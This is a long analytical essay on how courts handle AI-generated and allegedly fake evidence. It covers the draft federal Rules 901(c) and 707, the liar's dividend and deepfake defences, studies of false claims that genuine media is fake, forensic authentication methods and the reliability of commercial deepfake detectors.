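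**Grimm and Grossman's two steps.** The committee's draft closely follows a proposal by Grossman and Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge. *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) starts from the view that even computer scientists find it nearly impossible to tell authentic content from fake. As the law firm Quinn Emanuel summarises the proposal, the opponent must first show that a reasonable jury could find the item altered or fake. The proponent must then show that it is more likely than not authentic, and can do so with metadata, custody records, expert testimony or any other corroboration.

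An earlier version would have had the judge weigh the item's value as proof against its prejudicial effect. That test suited the problem poorly, because a disputed video's value as proof depends almost entirely on whether it is real. A judge who has not settled that question has little basis for assessing the video's value.

Wang and colleagues would raise the proponent's standard earlier, as soon as the opponent gives a "specific, articulable basis" for doubt. American police must meet a similar test before briefly stopping someone in the street. Giving a reason is easier than producing evidence, which helps an opponent who cannot yet examine the file but also makes it easier to object in bad faith. Any competent lawyer can point to blocky patches in a video sent through a messaging app, although compression routinely puts such patches in genuine videos. How well this rule worked would depend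 on whether judges asked if the stated reason made fabrication more likely.

**Duties on lawyers.** A 2025 Louisiana law requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before they offer it. This puts the work of checking on the side that usually has the easiest access to the source of a recording, before the other side has spent anything. But the National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* reports no confirmed case of a lawyer knowingly submitting AI-generated evidence. Such evidence is more likely to come from a client who deceives the lawyer, or from a litigant who has no lawyer and therefore no such duty.

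Under Rule 3.1 of the American Bar Association's model conduct rules, lawyers must also have a basis in law and fact for what they assert. Mitchell, a law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, suggests that judges remind lawyers who allege a deepfake of this duty. The duty protects no one unless judges enforce it, and she describes a trial in which the court let defence counsel question an agent about AI manipulation even though counsel could offer no support for the theory.

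States can change their evidence rules without waiting for the federal committee, although many model their rules on the federal ones. The Utah Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence (2025) listed changes to Utah's Rule 901 and a Rule 707 as "in draft" in January 2025.

### Whether a party without money could make the first showing

Shapiro asked how an opponent could ever produce enough evidence to trigger the draft's higher standard if AI fakes are undetectable. Capra acknowledged the difficulty but said that the circumstances could supply evidence, such as the device an item came from. Judge Furman later raised the opposite worry, that a defendant might trigger the standard just by swearing that he was not the person in the video. Capra replied that the judge would still have to find the sworn statement sufficient.

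Furman's reading follows from the standard. Under *Huddleston*, a judge who applies the reasonable-juror test does not weigh a witness's credibility. If the shop manager's word is enough to authenticate the video, the word of the man it depicts should be enough to challenge it, as long as he swears to something that points to fabrication. "That is my face, but I have never been in that car park" points to fabrication much more strongly than "That isn't me", which may mean only that the camera filmed someone who looks like him. His only risk in swearing to it is prosecution for perjury if he is lying.

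The objection is stronger when the party has no personal knowledge. A family disputing a will may face a recording of the dead man's voice, and an employer may be sued over a recording of someone who has since left the company. Neither can swear that the words were never spoken, so they need the file, someone who can analyse it, or other evidence.

In a memo of 15 September 2026, Capra proposed listing eight kinds of fact that could support the first showing. Brinsa counts at most two that concern what a person can see or hear in the item. Some, such as anomalous metadata or unexplained edits, would usually require the file and an expert. Others would not, so an opponent with little money can still point out that the proponent has produced only a copy, that nobody can account for the recording's whereabouts for some period, or that the proponent is known to use AI generators. The list also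 includes independent evidence, such as a bus ticket, that contradicts the item.

It is sensible to let an opponent who lacks access to the original file cite the proponent's failure to produce it as part of the challenge. That failure should rarely be enough alone, because people lose phones and save clips from group chats, and most of those clips are presumably real. A judge who treated a missing original as sufficient evidence of fabrication would raise the standard for many honest witnesses.

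Money also matters at the second step, though the debate has paid less attention to this. The woman in *Amyda* had no device, no original file and no digital history. If the imagined flatmate had appeared, the draft would have required the prosecution to prove authenticity by a preponderance of the evidence, and her testimony alone would ordinarily have fallen short. A company that keeps logs of its cameras could meet that standard within a day. A wealthy opponent could also pay an expert to search a genuine clip for enough oddities to make the first showing. Brinsa argues that courts will increasingly depend on records of how a file came to exist, and that someone usually owns those records.

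A federal criminal defendant who cannot afford an expert can ask the court to pay for one, but civil litigants generally have no such right. Judges could reduce this unfairness by treating access to evidence separately from the burden of persuasion. An opponent who gave a specific reason for doubt, of the sort Wang and colleagues describe, could obtain the original file or the records of the system that made it. The proponent would face a higher standard only if the opponent then found evidence of fabrication. The family in the will case would still have to pay an analyst, but they would have the file or records to examine.

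### What happened in Boston

The committee has worked on the problem since 2023. Capra's *Deepfakes Reach the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2024) reviewed the early calls for change, including a corroboration requirement and the Grimm and Grossman proposal. The committee considered a version of Rule 901(c) on 8 November 2024, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. By May 2026, the committee had refined the text but remained divided about whether courts needed it. The covering report concluded that an amendment was not yet warranted because few courts had faced the issue, but that the committee should keep a draft ready.

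Delay matters because federal rulemaking is slow. Judge Furman told members in May that even if they published the draft that summer, it could not take effect before 1 December 2028. The federal public defender on the committee wanted to publish it for comment, but others thought the committee should not publish a rule merely to gather information. The members took no vote but agreed to hear from technologists and trial lawyers in the autumn. Furman acknowledged that this would add another year.

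That meeting took place in Boston on 15 October 2026. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, it was to consider whether draft Rule 901(c) was necessary, along with a companion draft, Rule 707, on AI output offered as evidence. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told the committee that she did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. She said that each company has its own watermarking system and that none will be completely reliable. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said that people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media. The panel also included independent researchers, including Farid, but headlines focused on the companies' warning, as in International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

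If Anderson is right, judges have more reason to examine disputed recordings before a jury sees them, but opponents will find it harder to prove that they should. Her prediction concerns detection from the image itself, so it does not affect evidence from outside the image, such as the repair log, the bus ticket or the missing original, and most of Capra's proposed list is evidence of that kind.

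Five days after the meeting, Brinsa still described the text as a working draft that the committee had not approved. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. The parent committee, which must agree before any draft goes out for public comment, next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*. For now, federal judges apply Rule 901(a) even when an opponent has good evidence of fabrication.

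### Suspicion that is specific to the item

Whether or not the draft is adopted, its order of steps is a good model for an AI authenticity tool. Before lowering its assessment of a clip, a tool should find something about the file or its history that would be less likely if the file were genuine. It should not lower the assessment just because convincing fakes exist or because the clip shows the sort of event that people like to fake. Missing metadata may qualify if the file supposedly came straight from a camera that always records it, but it means very little if the clip arrived through an app that strips metadata from everything.

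Once a tool finds a specific reason to doubt a clip, it can reasonably ask for stronger evidence than it would otherwise accept, such as the original file or an earlier copy. If the user cannot supply either, the tool should report that the clip's authenticity is unproven. A judge who excludes a video at the second step of draft Rule 901(c) has found only that the proponent did not show that it is probably authentic, and may think the chances are even. A report of "fake" on the same evidence would imply that someone fabricated the video, when the evidence supported only doubt.

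## The liar's dividend, or calling genuine recordings fake

Wrongly reporting a genuine recording as fake helps anyone it incriminates. That person may benefit from what researchers call the liar's dividend, the advantage of being able to dismiss genuine evidence as fake because people know that fakes exist. The term comes from Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron's *Deep Fakes* (2019), a law review article that considered two ways the technology could help people deny the truth. A guilty person could fabricate a recording that contradicts a true accusation, but someone may expose the fabrication. Calling the real recording a deepfake is usually safer. Chesney and Citron expected this denial to work better as the public learned more about deepfakes, so campaigns to warn the public could also help liars.

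Someone who gains from the liar's dividend knows that the recording is genuine, while an honest doubter is unsure and wants to find out. The New York Times, for example, received three photographs of the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro and could not verify any of them in the short time before it went to print, according to Mondaq's *Maduro photos show the challenge of determining whether evidence is AI generated*. Better information could have settled the newspaper's doubt. General cynicism differs from both because it doesn't depend on anyone denying the recording. A viewer who distrusts all video will discount a genuine clip even if the person in it admits to what it shows.

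A judge can rarely tell whether someone who calls a recording fake is lying or sincerely doubts it, because that depends on what the person privately knows. The judge can much more easily see whether the person has offered any support for the claim.

### Why the denial is cheap

A man filmed taking a bribe can now say that the video is AI, and his listeners know enough about deepfakes to find that possible, even if he has no expert, no copy of the file and no theory about who made it. Twenty years ago, he would have had to explain it, perhaps by saying that it showed a lookalike or that a skilled editor had altered it, and people would then have asked who had gone to such trouble and why.

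When someone alleges that a genuine recording is fake, the person relying on it may have to find the original phone, pay an analyst and trace everyone who handled the file. *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI* (Merminod, Dingle and Nickerson, 2026) notes that resolving even a false allegation of fakery adds cost and delay. A rich opponent may therefore benefit from making the allegation even if it eventually fails.

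Someone who calls a genuine recording fake doesn't have to convince everybody. A criminal defendant only needs to give jurors a reasonable doubt, and a politician only needs to give supporters an excuse to stay loyal. Chesney and Citron expected the claim to appeal most to people who already wanted to disbelieve the recording.

A person who falsely claims under oath that a genuine video is fake risks prosecution for perjury, and anyone caught lying about a video loses credibility on other matters. But a lawyer can suggest to a jury that a video could be a deepfake without testifying, and the client may never have to make that claim under oath.

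### What the experiments found

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether false claims of fakery help the politicians who make them. The study ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some participants read about it and others watched the video.

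In four of the experiments, participants then saw either no response from the politician or a false claim that the story was misinformation. One version of the claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true nowadays, and another blamed political opponents. Participants then reported whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

When the report was written, both versions of the false claim raised support for the politician, by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations across the experiments. Political psychologists consider this a small-to-medium effect. In the first experiment, 44% of those who read a written report and saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false claim. Even supporters of the opposing party became slightly less negative toward the politician.

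Schiff and colleagues made four comparisons between falsely calling a video a deepfake and staying silent, and the false claim helped in only one. In that case, the claim blamed opponents, and the experiment ran just after the 2022 elections. Calling a video a deepfake implies that someone went to the trouble of making one, whereas a written story can be false because a reporter made a mistake. The claims about video may therefore have seemed less plausible for reasons other than the persuasive power of video.

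Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found the opposite for video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring words during a speech. They asked participants to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the clip was a deepfake. Those who read the false statement rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale and were more inclined to think the clip was manipulated.

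| Genuine evidence | What the false claim was compared with | Result for the politician | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written report | Silence | Gained support | Schiff and colleagues |
| Written report | An apology | Gained support | Schiff and colleagues |
| Written report | A plain denial | No clear difference | Schiff and colleagues |
| Video | Silence | Gained support in one comparison of four | Schiff and colleagues |
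| Video | An apology | Higher leadership ratings | Grohmann and colleagues |

The two video findings conflict less than they seem to. A politician who apologizes for being drunk at work confirms that it happened, which would lower anyone's ratings. Grohmann and colleagues did not include a group that saw no response, so they could not separate the benefit of the lie from the harm of the confession. Their analysis suggests that the confession mattered a great deal, because increased suspicion of the clip accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in ratings.

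One of their smaller results is more worrying for courts. Even after reading an apology in which the politician admitted the video was genuine, participants gave one of the two clips an average manipulation rating of 4.1, on a scale where 4 meant "undecided".

If "that story is misinformation" works no better than a plain denial such as "I never said that", the liar's dividend may be little more than the old advantage of lying. Schiff and colleagues also raise the possibility that plain denials have become more effective because people now distrust what they see and read. Their experiment could not separate the two explanations.

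Neither study found that a single false claim reduced general trust in the media, although that trust was already low among the Americans, at 23% to 33%. This supports treating general cynicism as a separate problem.

The more reassuring result on video is older. Schiff and colleagues finished collecting data in November 2022, when few people had seen a convincing AI-generated video, so jurors in 2026 may trust video less than those participants did.

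### The deepfake defence in court

Lawyers use the term "deepfake defence" for claiming in court that a genuine recording is fake. Starling Lab observed in June 2026 that very few deepfakes had appeared in court but that parties had begun to call authentic evidence fake without any support.

In *Huang v. Tesla* (2023), the family of a man who died in a Tesla while using its self-driving feature wanted to rely on recorded statements by the company's chief executive, Elon Musk. According to NAPCO, Tesla's lawyers argued that the video could be a deepfake because Musk, like other famous people, is often the subject of deepfakes. The judge rejected the argument because it would let any famous person disown anything they said in public.

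Defendants charged over the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol also argued that evidence against them could be fake. Guy Reffitt's lawyer argued that the prosecution's evidence could be a deepfake, but a jury convicted Reffitt in 2022. In *United States v. Doolin*, the court admitted a video despite the defence's argument that it could have been fabricated.

The accused in *R. v. Medow*, the Ontario body-camera case, went further and alleged a police conspiracy to frame him. His charges included impersonating a police officer and assaulting an officer who had stopped another motorist. According to CANTECH Law's *That’s not me, that’s a deepfake!* (2026), the officer's body camera and squad car camera had both recorded the whole encounter. Justice Brock Jones declined to infer that anyone had altered the footage to incriminate the accused.

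The Capitol and *Medow* recordings were hard to dismiss partly because other cameras had filmed the same events. To fake the *Medow* footage, someone would have had to fabricate two matching videos from different angles. The woman in *Amyda* had a single file from an unknown device, and many people who record abuse or threats at home are in the same position.

These failures may give too favourable a picture of how courts handle the tactic. If a prosecutor drops a case because the defence has called the main video a deepfake, or a plaintiff accepts a smaller settlement for the same reason, no judge writes an opinion about it. In Jessica Mach's *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules* (2026), the Canadian litigator Emily Hazlett makes a similar point about fabricated evidence. Nobody detects a successful deepfake, she says, so it never appears in the reported cases.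 She adds that the few Canadian cases so far have mostly been criminal ones involving the deepfake defence.

Researchers studying recordings made by members of the public had not seen the tactic of calling genuine recordings fake in proceedings over mass atrocities by about mid-2025, according to the Academy of Social Sciences' *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*. They thought it might become popular in trials over Ukraine and Gaza.

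### What judges can do about baseless claims

American judges can already stop some of these arguments. Rule 403 lets them exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweigh its value. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), the defence wanted to show the jury how easily someone can fake a text message. The trial judge refused, and the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed. It said the defence wanted to cast doubt on screenshots in general "without any effort to identify a connection to Peterson's case".

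The demonstration would have accurately shown that text messages are easy to fake. But that is true in every trial involving text messages, so it could not help the jury decide whether anyone had faked these. Evidence that a witness had installed a message-faking app the day before could have helped, because it would have been about these particular messages.

Judges can also control what lawyers say. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), defence counsel told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The defendant won, but the federal trial court in New York set the verdict aside. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules relies on both cases in its note to draft Rule 901(c). The draft rule deals only with challenges to particular items.

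The plaintiff in *Lee* could get another chance because the case was civil. That remedy is unavailable if a defence lawyer makes the same baseless argument in an assault trial and the jury acquits, because the acquittal stands. In criminal trials the judge therefore has to act before the jury hears the argument, or at least as soon as counsel makes it. Some judges do neither, as in Mitchell's example of the agent questioned about AI manipulation.

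Judges also have to be careful not to stop legitimate challenges. A defendant is entitled to test the prosecution's evidence, for example by asking a detective whether anyone examined the original phone. Under *Peterson* and *Lee*, a judge may stop arguments such as telling the jury that nobody can trust video any more.

### Two risks in Canadian courts

Merminod and colleagues describe fabricated evidence and false claims of fabrication as two sides of the same problem. The Canadian Judicial Council also warns judges about both in its 2026 guidance.

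Justice Jones guarded against both in *Medow*. He took judicial notice that realistic deepfakes are widespread, meaning he accepted this as a fact without requiring proof. He also warned that the separate hearing at which a Canadian judge decides whether digital evidence is admissible must not become meaningless. But neither point made the footage in front of him suspect.

Reducing one of the two risks can increase the other. The Canada Evidence Act presumes that an electronic record is authentic if the system that stored it was working properly, according to Mach. This lets courts quickly reject many baseless denials. But Kelly Friedman, another litigator Mach interviewed, argues that many deepfakes could meet the same standard, because a working phone stores a fabricated video as faithfully as a real one. AI authenticity tools have a similar problem, since lowering a detector's threshold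 to catch more fakes also makes it flag more genuine recordings, which supports false denials.

### An allegation that names no recording

After riots broke out across France on 17 October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of spreading false accounts of the riots and said that AI-generated images showed events that had never happened. He did not identify the images or explain how he knew they were false. These details come from a newsletter article, *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026), which took them from Associated Press and AFP reports.

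Macron was at least partly right that fakes were circulating. Le Monde described allegedly AI-generated pictures of a protester dressed as the Pink Panther and of an elderly couple whom rioters had supposedly stripped. But it also described livestreamed violence and looting, and Reuters documented clashes and fires. There is no evidence that Macron knowingly called a genuine recording fake, so this isn't a proven example of the liar's dividend.

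The allegation did harm because it was vague. A shopkeeper who had filmed looters breaking his window could not show that Macron was wrong about his video, because Macron had not mentioned it. Anyone who preferred to disbelieve the shopkeeper could still cite Macron. If Macron had named the Pink Panther picture, reporters could have checked it, and the shopkeeper's video would have been unaffected.

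### When a tool agrees with the denial

The denials in *Huang* and *Medow* failed largely because nothing specific supported them. If an AI authenticity tool wrongly flags a genuine recording as fake, the accused can produce a screenshot with a product name, the recording's file name and a result such as "97% AI-generated". This looks like the recording-specific evidence that courts have told challengers to provide.

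Partner-violence cases are especially vulnerable to false claims that a genuine recording is fake. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Annex B Case Studies* (2025) describes trials that set one person's word against another's, in which lawyers routinely question both about old voicemails, texts and emails. Allegations that the complainant has invented the abuse, perhaps to win custody of children, are already common. Suppose a woman has a genuine voicemail in which her former husband threatens her. If he says that she cloned his voice, the court has to weigh his word against hers and the recording. If a detector also mistakenly labels the voicemail synthetic, he appears to have independent support.

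A judge may exclude the screenshot, or an expert may explain why it is worthless. But the woman may first have to persuade a police officer, an employer or her own family, none of whom apply rules of evidence. In one experiment in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026), a false warning that a genuine video was a deepfake made people more inclined to think it fake, though another experiment found no clear effect.

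The husband can also run several detectors and show people only the result that suits him. If ten detectors each give a false alarm on 5% of genuine recordings, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags the genuine voicemail is about 40%. Real detectors tend to make some of the same mistakes, which would lower the figure. He could also compress or crop the recording and try again. Anyone shown such a screenshot should ask which other tools he used and what they reported.

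But reliable tools also expose false denials. If the husband calls a genuine voicemail fake and a trustworthy test shows otherwise, he loses the argument and some of his credibility. A further experiment, described in *Cry fake news and gain support*, a digest of the research by Schiff and colleagues, provides some support for this. It found that fact-checking can eliminate the politician's gain.

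But a fact-checker can find the full speech, other footage of it and people who were in the room, while a detector can report only that it found no trace of AI. The husband can answer that the newest voice generators leave none, which is a reasonable objection if the detector often misses new fakes. A false alarm would therefore help him more than a correct result would help her.

The reply is much stronger for evidence that a later fabricator could not easily have produced. The phone company may have logged a call from his number when the voicemail was left, or the woman may have forwarded the voicemail to her sister that night, before any custody dispute began. A signed provenance record from the time could serve the same purpose, if the phone creates one. A tool that helped her find and preserve such records would make the husband's denial harder to sustain, without having to decide from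 the sound alone whether the voice was his.

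## When courts accept expert or machine opinion on manipulation

Suppose the dispute over the threatening voicemail reaches a jury in a court that follows the federal rules. The former husband wants to show the jurors a screenshot of a detector labeling the voicemail "97% AI-generated". The woman wants a forensic examiner to testify that the voicemail is genuine. The jury can hear the voicemail if a reasonable juror could find it authentic. The standard for the examiner's opinion is stricter, because the judge must first find it more likely than not that the opinion is reliable. The husband's screenshot comes without an expert, and the federal rules do not make clear which of the two standards it has to meet.

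### How judges screen expert opinion

Rule 702 requires an expert witness to have relevant expertise. The party calling the witness must also show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case.

The 2023 amendment that added the "more likely than not" wording also tightened the last requirement, so that even an expert with a sound method cannot claim more than the method supports. Its explanatory note says that forensic examiners in particular should not claim complete certainty if their method is subjective, and that judges should get an estimate of the method's error rate where possible.

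Federal judges start with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) when deciding whether a method is reliable. In that case, the Supreme Court suggested considering whether the method has been tested and peer-reviewed, how often it errs, what standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientific community accepts it. A method can pass without satisfying every factor.

Some states, including Washington, New York and California, still use versions of the older test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court rejected a lie detector based on blood pressure because specialists had not generally accepted it. The test is attractive because judges can apply it without understanding statistics. But it excludes a new method with excellent test results until specialists accept it, and it can admit a method they have used for decades even if nobody has measured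 its errors.

### What an examiner does with a disputed file

A forensic examiner usually looks at the structure of a file before studying the picture or sound. A phone writes the parts of a video file in a characteristic order and adds metadata such as the model, the time and the software version. The examiner compares these with test files from the same model. If a clip supposedly came straight from a phone but has the structure of a file from an editing program, someone has at least saved it again. There may be an innocent reason for saving it again, and a careful forger can edit metadata. This comparison has no general error rate, because the result depends on which phones and programs the examiner has samples from.

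Compression traces can show whether part of a photograph was processed differently from the rest. The JPEG format divides a photograph into blocks of eight by eight pixels and rounds the numbers describing each block. Saving the photograph again at a different quality rounds them a second time, which leaves regular gaps and peaks in how often each value occurs. If most of a photograph shows two rounds of rounding but one face shows only one, someone may have pasted in the face. Researchers have published error rates for such tests, but the rates change with the quality settings, and sending the file through a messaging app can destroy the pattern.

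The best-known error rates are for matching pictures to cameras by sensor noise. Tiny manufacturing differences make some of a sensor's pixels slightly more sensitive than others. The examiner takes many test pictures with the suspected camera, averages out the scenes to leave the sensor's pattern, and measures how closely the disputed picture matches it. In *Large Scale Test of Sensor Fingerprint Camera Identification* (2009), Goljan, Fridrich and Filler tested this on more than a million pictures from 6,896 cameras. They set the threshold so that fewer than about one comparison in 40,000 gave a false match, and the method missed the right camera about 2.4% of the time. A federal court in Alabama admitted such evidence in *United States v. Railey* in 2011.

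Those figures did not hold for newer phones. Iuliani, Fontani and Piva, in *A Leak in PRNU Based Source Identification* (2021), tested 54 recent smartphone models and found that many Samsung, Xiaomi and Huawei phones shared patterns with other phones, which produced far more false matches. An examiner who quoted the 2009 error rate for a picture from one of those phones would be giving the court a published number that no longer applied. Even a correct match does not show that the content is authentic, because a phone that films a fabricated video playing on a screen will leave its own noise pattern in the new file.

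Examiners also check lighting and geometry. In a scene lit by one lamp, a straight line drawn from any point on a shadow through the part of the object that cast it should lead back to the lamp. If the lines for two people lead to different places, someone may have combined two pictures. Published work on this method mostly demonstrates the geometry on selected photographs and does not measure how often examiners misjudge the shadows.

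Examining the source device is often the most useful step. The examiner looks for the original file, the entry the phone made when it saved the file, and backups from the same day. For the voicemail, the phone company's records would serve a similar purpose. How much these records prove depends on how hard they would be to forge, which a single error rate does not measure.

An examiner normally combines several of these steps into one opinion, so the error rate of one step is not the error rate of the opinion. Measuring the opinion's error rate would require giving many examiners a mixture of genuine and altered recordings and counting their mistakes. Media examination needs a study like the FBI-backed one done for fingerprints in 2011, in which 169 examiners wrongly matched prints from different people 0.1% of the time and wrongly excluded prints from the same person 7.5% of the time.

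### The enhanced video in *State v. Puloka*

Joshua Puloka faced trial in King County, Washington, for shooting three people dead at a bar near Seattle in 2021, and claimed self-defence. A bystander's phone video of part of the shooting was blurred and low-resolution. The defence hired a video producer, who sharpened it with an AI program from Topaz Labs, and offered the sharpened version as evidence.

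The producer did not know what videos the company had used to train the program or whether the program used generative AI. The prosecution's forensic video analyst testified that the enhanced frames had about 16 times as many pixels as the originals. The program had added the extra pixels by a method that no forensic video expert had reviewed, and some of the detail was false.

In March 2024 Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced version. Washington uses *Frye*, and the defence had not shown that forensic video analysts accepted the technique. Video producers' routine use of such programs did not help the defence, because their work does not require the added detail to be true. The judge also thought the video would confuse the jury and lead to a trial within the trial about how the program worked. Both sides could still use the original clip.

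*Puloka* is one trial judge's ruling, so it does not bind other courts, and it concerns software that changes a recording rather than software that classifies one. But a detector would raise the same question of whose acceptance counts, and its popularity with journalists or content moderators would not establish that forensic examiners accept it. The case also shows that hiring a witness is not enough if the witness cannot explain the tool.

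### Machine output without an expert

When an expert relies on software, judges can use Rule 702 to examine the software too. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) collected recent examples in its May agenda book. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a federal court in Delaware rejected an expert's use of a program that scored the importance of patents, because he could not explain how it calculated the scores. In *Matter of Weber*, an expert had checked his damages figures with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot but could not remember what he had typed. The New York judge entered the same prompt into Copilot several times and got a different figure each time. A general chatbot's answers about a photograph would be open to the same objection if they contradicted each other, as Gemini's did when The Intercept tested it.

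A party can avoid this scrutiny by not calling an expert. Someone who only ran the program can describe its output, or the party can submit a written certificate under Rule 902(13). Rule 702 does not clearly apply in either case, because nobody is testifying as an expert. The party can rely on Rule 901(b)(9), which covers evidence that a process "produces an accurate result". Because this is an authentication rule, the party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to accept the result as accurate.

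*United States v. Gafford* (2025) shows how little evidence a court may require to authenticate a device's output. A woman whose mail had gone missing put an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in an envelope addressed to her own home. The signal led to the home of Gafford, who was later tried for delaying and embezzling mail. He objected that she could not explain how an AirTag works. The Eighth Circuit held that her testimony was enough, partly because she had first tested the device by mailing it to her brother. Capra commented that this foundation is sufficient only under the low standard of Rule 901(b)(9).

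The result in *Gafford* was probably right, since AirTags are familiar devices and the address matched a suspect. But the same reasoning would be dangerous if applied to a deepfake detector. The husband could test the detector on one voicemail he knew was real and one he had generated himself, then testify that it labelled both correctly, even though random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time.

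Some judges demand more even without a new rule. In *United States v. Gogic*, a drug-trafficking case in New York, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of messages that European police had taken from the encrypted phone service SkyECC. The judge found the prosecutors' generic certificate insufficient when they could not explain how the police had captured or decrypted the messages. But Capra thought it risky to depend on authentication rules to test reliability, because they are not designed for that.

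### Draft Rule 707

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a first version of Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. That version would have applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if the same evidence would have been expert testimony coming from a person. It exempted "simple scientific instruments" such as thermometers. The revised draft of May 2026 instead covers products of artificial intelligence, drops that exemption and requires the party offering the evidence to give reasonable notice.

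Under the revised draft, a party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. In exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof, and the draft's note mentions convincing validation tests and studies showing a low error rate. The judge would also consider several questions about the system:

- Has anyone validated it in circumstances "sufficiently similar to the case at hand"?
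- Does its training data represent the kind of material in the case?
- Have people independent of the developer evaluated it, and can the opponent get access to it?
- Has the opponent received about as much information as a human expert would have to disclose?
- What records does the system keep, and can someone reproduce the output?

If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result. But the party offering it can overcome this by having an expert describe how the developers trained the system and show from validation studies that it seldom errs. Feigenson and Carney, in an article excerpted in the agenda book, defend relying on tests. They cite the AI textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who say that most people would rather board a well-maintained plane that has flown safely 100 times than an untested plane with a detailed explanation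 of why it is safe.

That argument works only if the tests resemble the conditions of the actual flight. Another article in the agenda book, by Jurs and DeVito, describes a system that learned to tell huskies from wolves by looking for snow in the background. It would have passed any test that used similar photographs. A voice detector could fail in the same way if its developers trained it on studio recordings of real people and compressed clips of cloned voices, because it might learn to detect compression. It could then flag any genuine voicemail as fake. For authenticity tools, validation in similar circumstances is therefore the most important item in the note.

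### What the public comments objected to

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reported receiving 59 comments on the first version of the rule, including 27 that opposed it, 27 that supported it with changes and three that supported it without reservation. Many lawyers thought the rule would make AI evidence easier to admit. Andrea Roth, the Berkeley law professor who first suggested it, replied that courts can already admit such evidence without an expert and that the rule would add a requirement.

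The most common complaint was that "machine-generated" is too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) pointed out that a computer printout is literally machine-generated. Capra answered that the rule covered only output equivalent to an expert's opinion, which excludes a dashcam because it simply records what happens. The revised wording helps, but cameras are becoming a poor example of machines that only record. A phone whose AI zoom fills in the characters on a distant number plate is inferring them, and a person who reconstructed the plate would probably have to testify as an expert.

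The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association wanted the rule to require an expert in every case. The ACLU argued that documents cannot be cross-examined and often come from the company selling the product. The committee preferred to leave room for better forms of validation. The ACLU's argument is stronger for today's deepfake detectors, because someone has to explain whether a test on one kind of recording applies to another.

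The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argued that Rule 702 is the wrong model because it was written for people and does not mention training data. Capra replied that judges already use the rule to examine software that experts rely on. He also objected to holding a program to different standards depending on whether an expert uses it. That seems right, and the list in the revised note now covers training data.

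The Department of Justice called the rule premature and said Rule 702 already covers AI-generated evidence, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. *Gafford* is a reason to doubt that Rule 702 covers everything it should. The department's more interesting objection was that hearings would focus on a tool rather than one expert's opinion, so a ruling could affect later cases and parties might choose their cases strategically. A detector company could first seek approval in a case with a pristine file from an old voice generator, then cite that ruling in a dispute over a compressed voicemail. Judges could prevent this by approving a tool only for the kind of material used to validate it.

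In May the committee decided the revised draft would need another round of public comment, but did not ask for one before the October meeting in Boston. Any version of the rule was then more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Law360 lists the difficulty of defining AI among the reasons the project has since stalled.

### A commercial detector in front of the judge

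Suppose the husband's detector comes from a company that advertises 98% accuracy on its own test collection, keeps its model and training data secret, and updates the model every month. He ran the detector on a copy of the voicemail that had passed through a messaging app. The table applies Rule 702, the *Daubert* factors and the revised draft of Rule 707 to these facts.

| Requirement | What the husband can show | Likely result |
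|---|---|---|
| Helps the jury | People are poor at recognising cloned voices | Pass |
| Sufficient facts or data | He tested a compressed copy, though the original exists | Fail |
| Tested, with a known error rate | The company's own test and one overall figure | Doubtful |
| Peer review | Published research on similar detectors, but not on this one | Doubtful |
| Standards for its use | The company's chosen threshold and no rule against trying other tools | Fail |
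| General acceptance | Customers, but no evidence about forensic examiners | Fail |
| Validated in similar circumstances | No test on compressed voicemails | Fail |
| Independent evaluation | None of the version he used | Fail |
| Access for the opponent | The woman can buy a subscription but cannot examine the model | Fail |
| Expert to explain it | Only a screenshot | Fail |
| Notice | He can send her the screenshot before trial | Pass |

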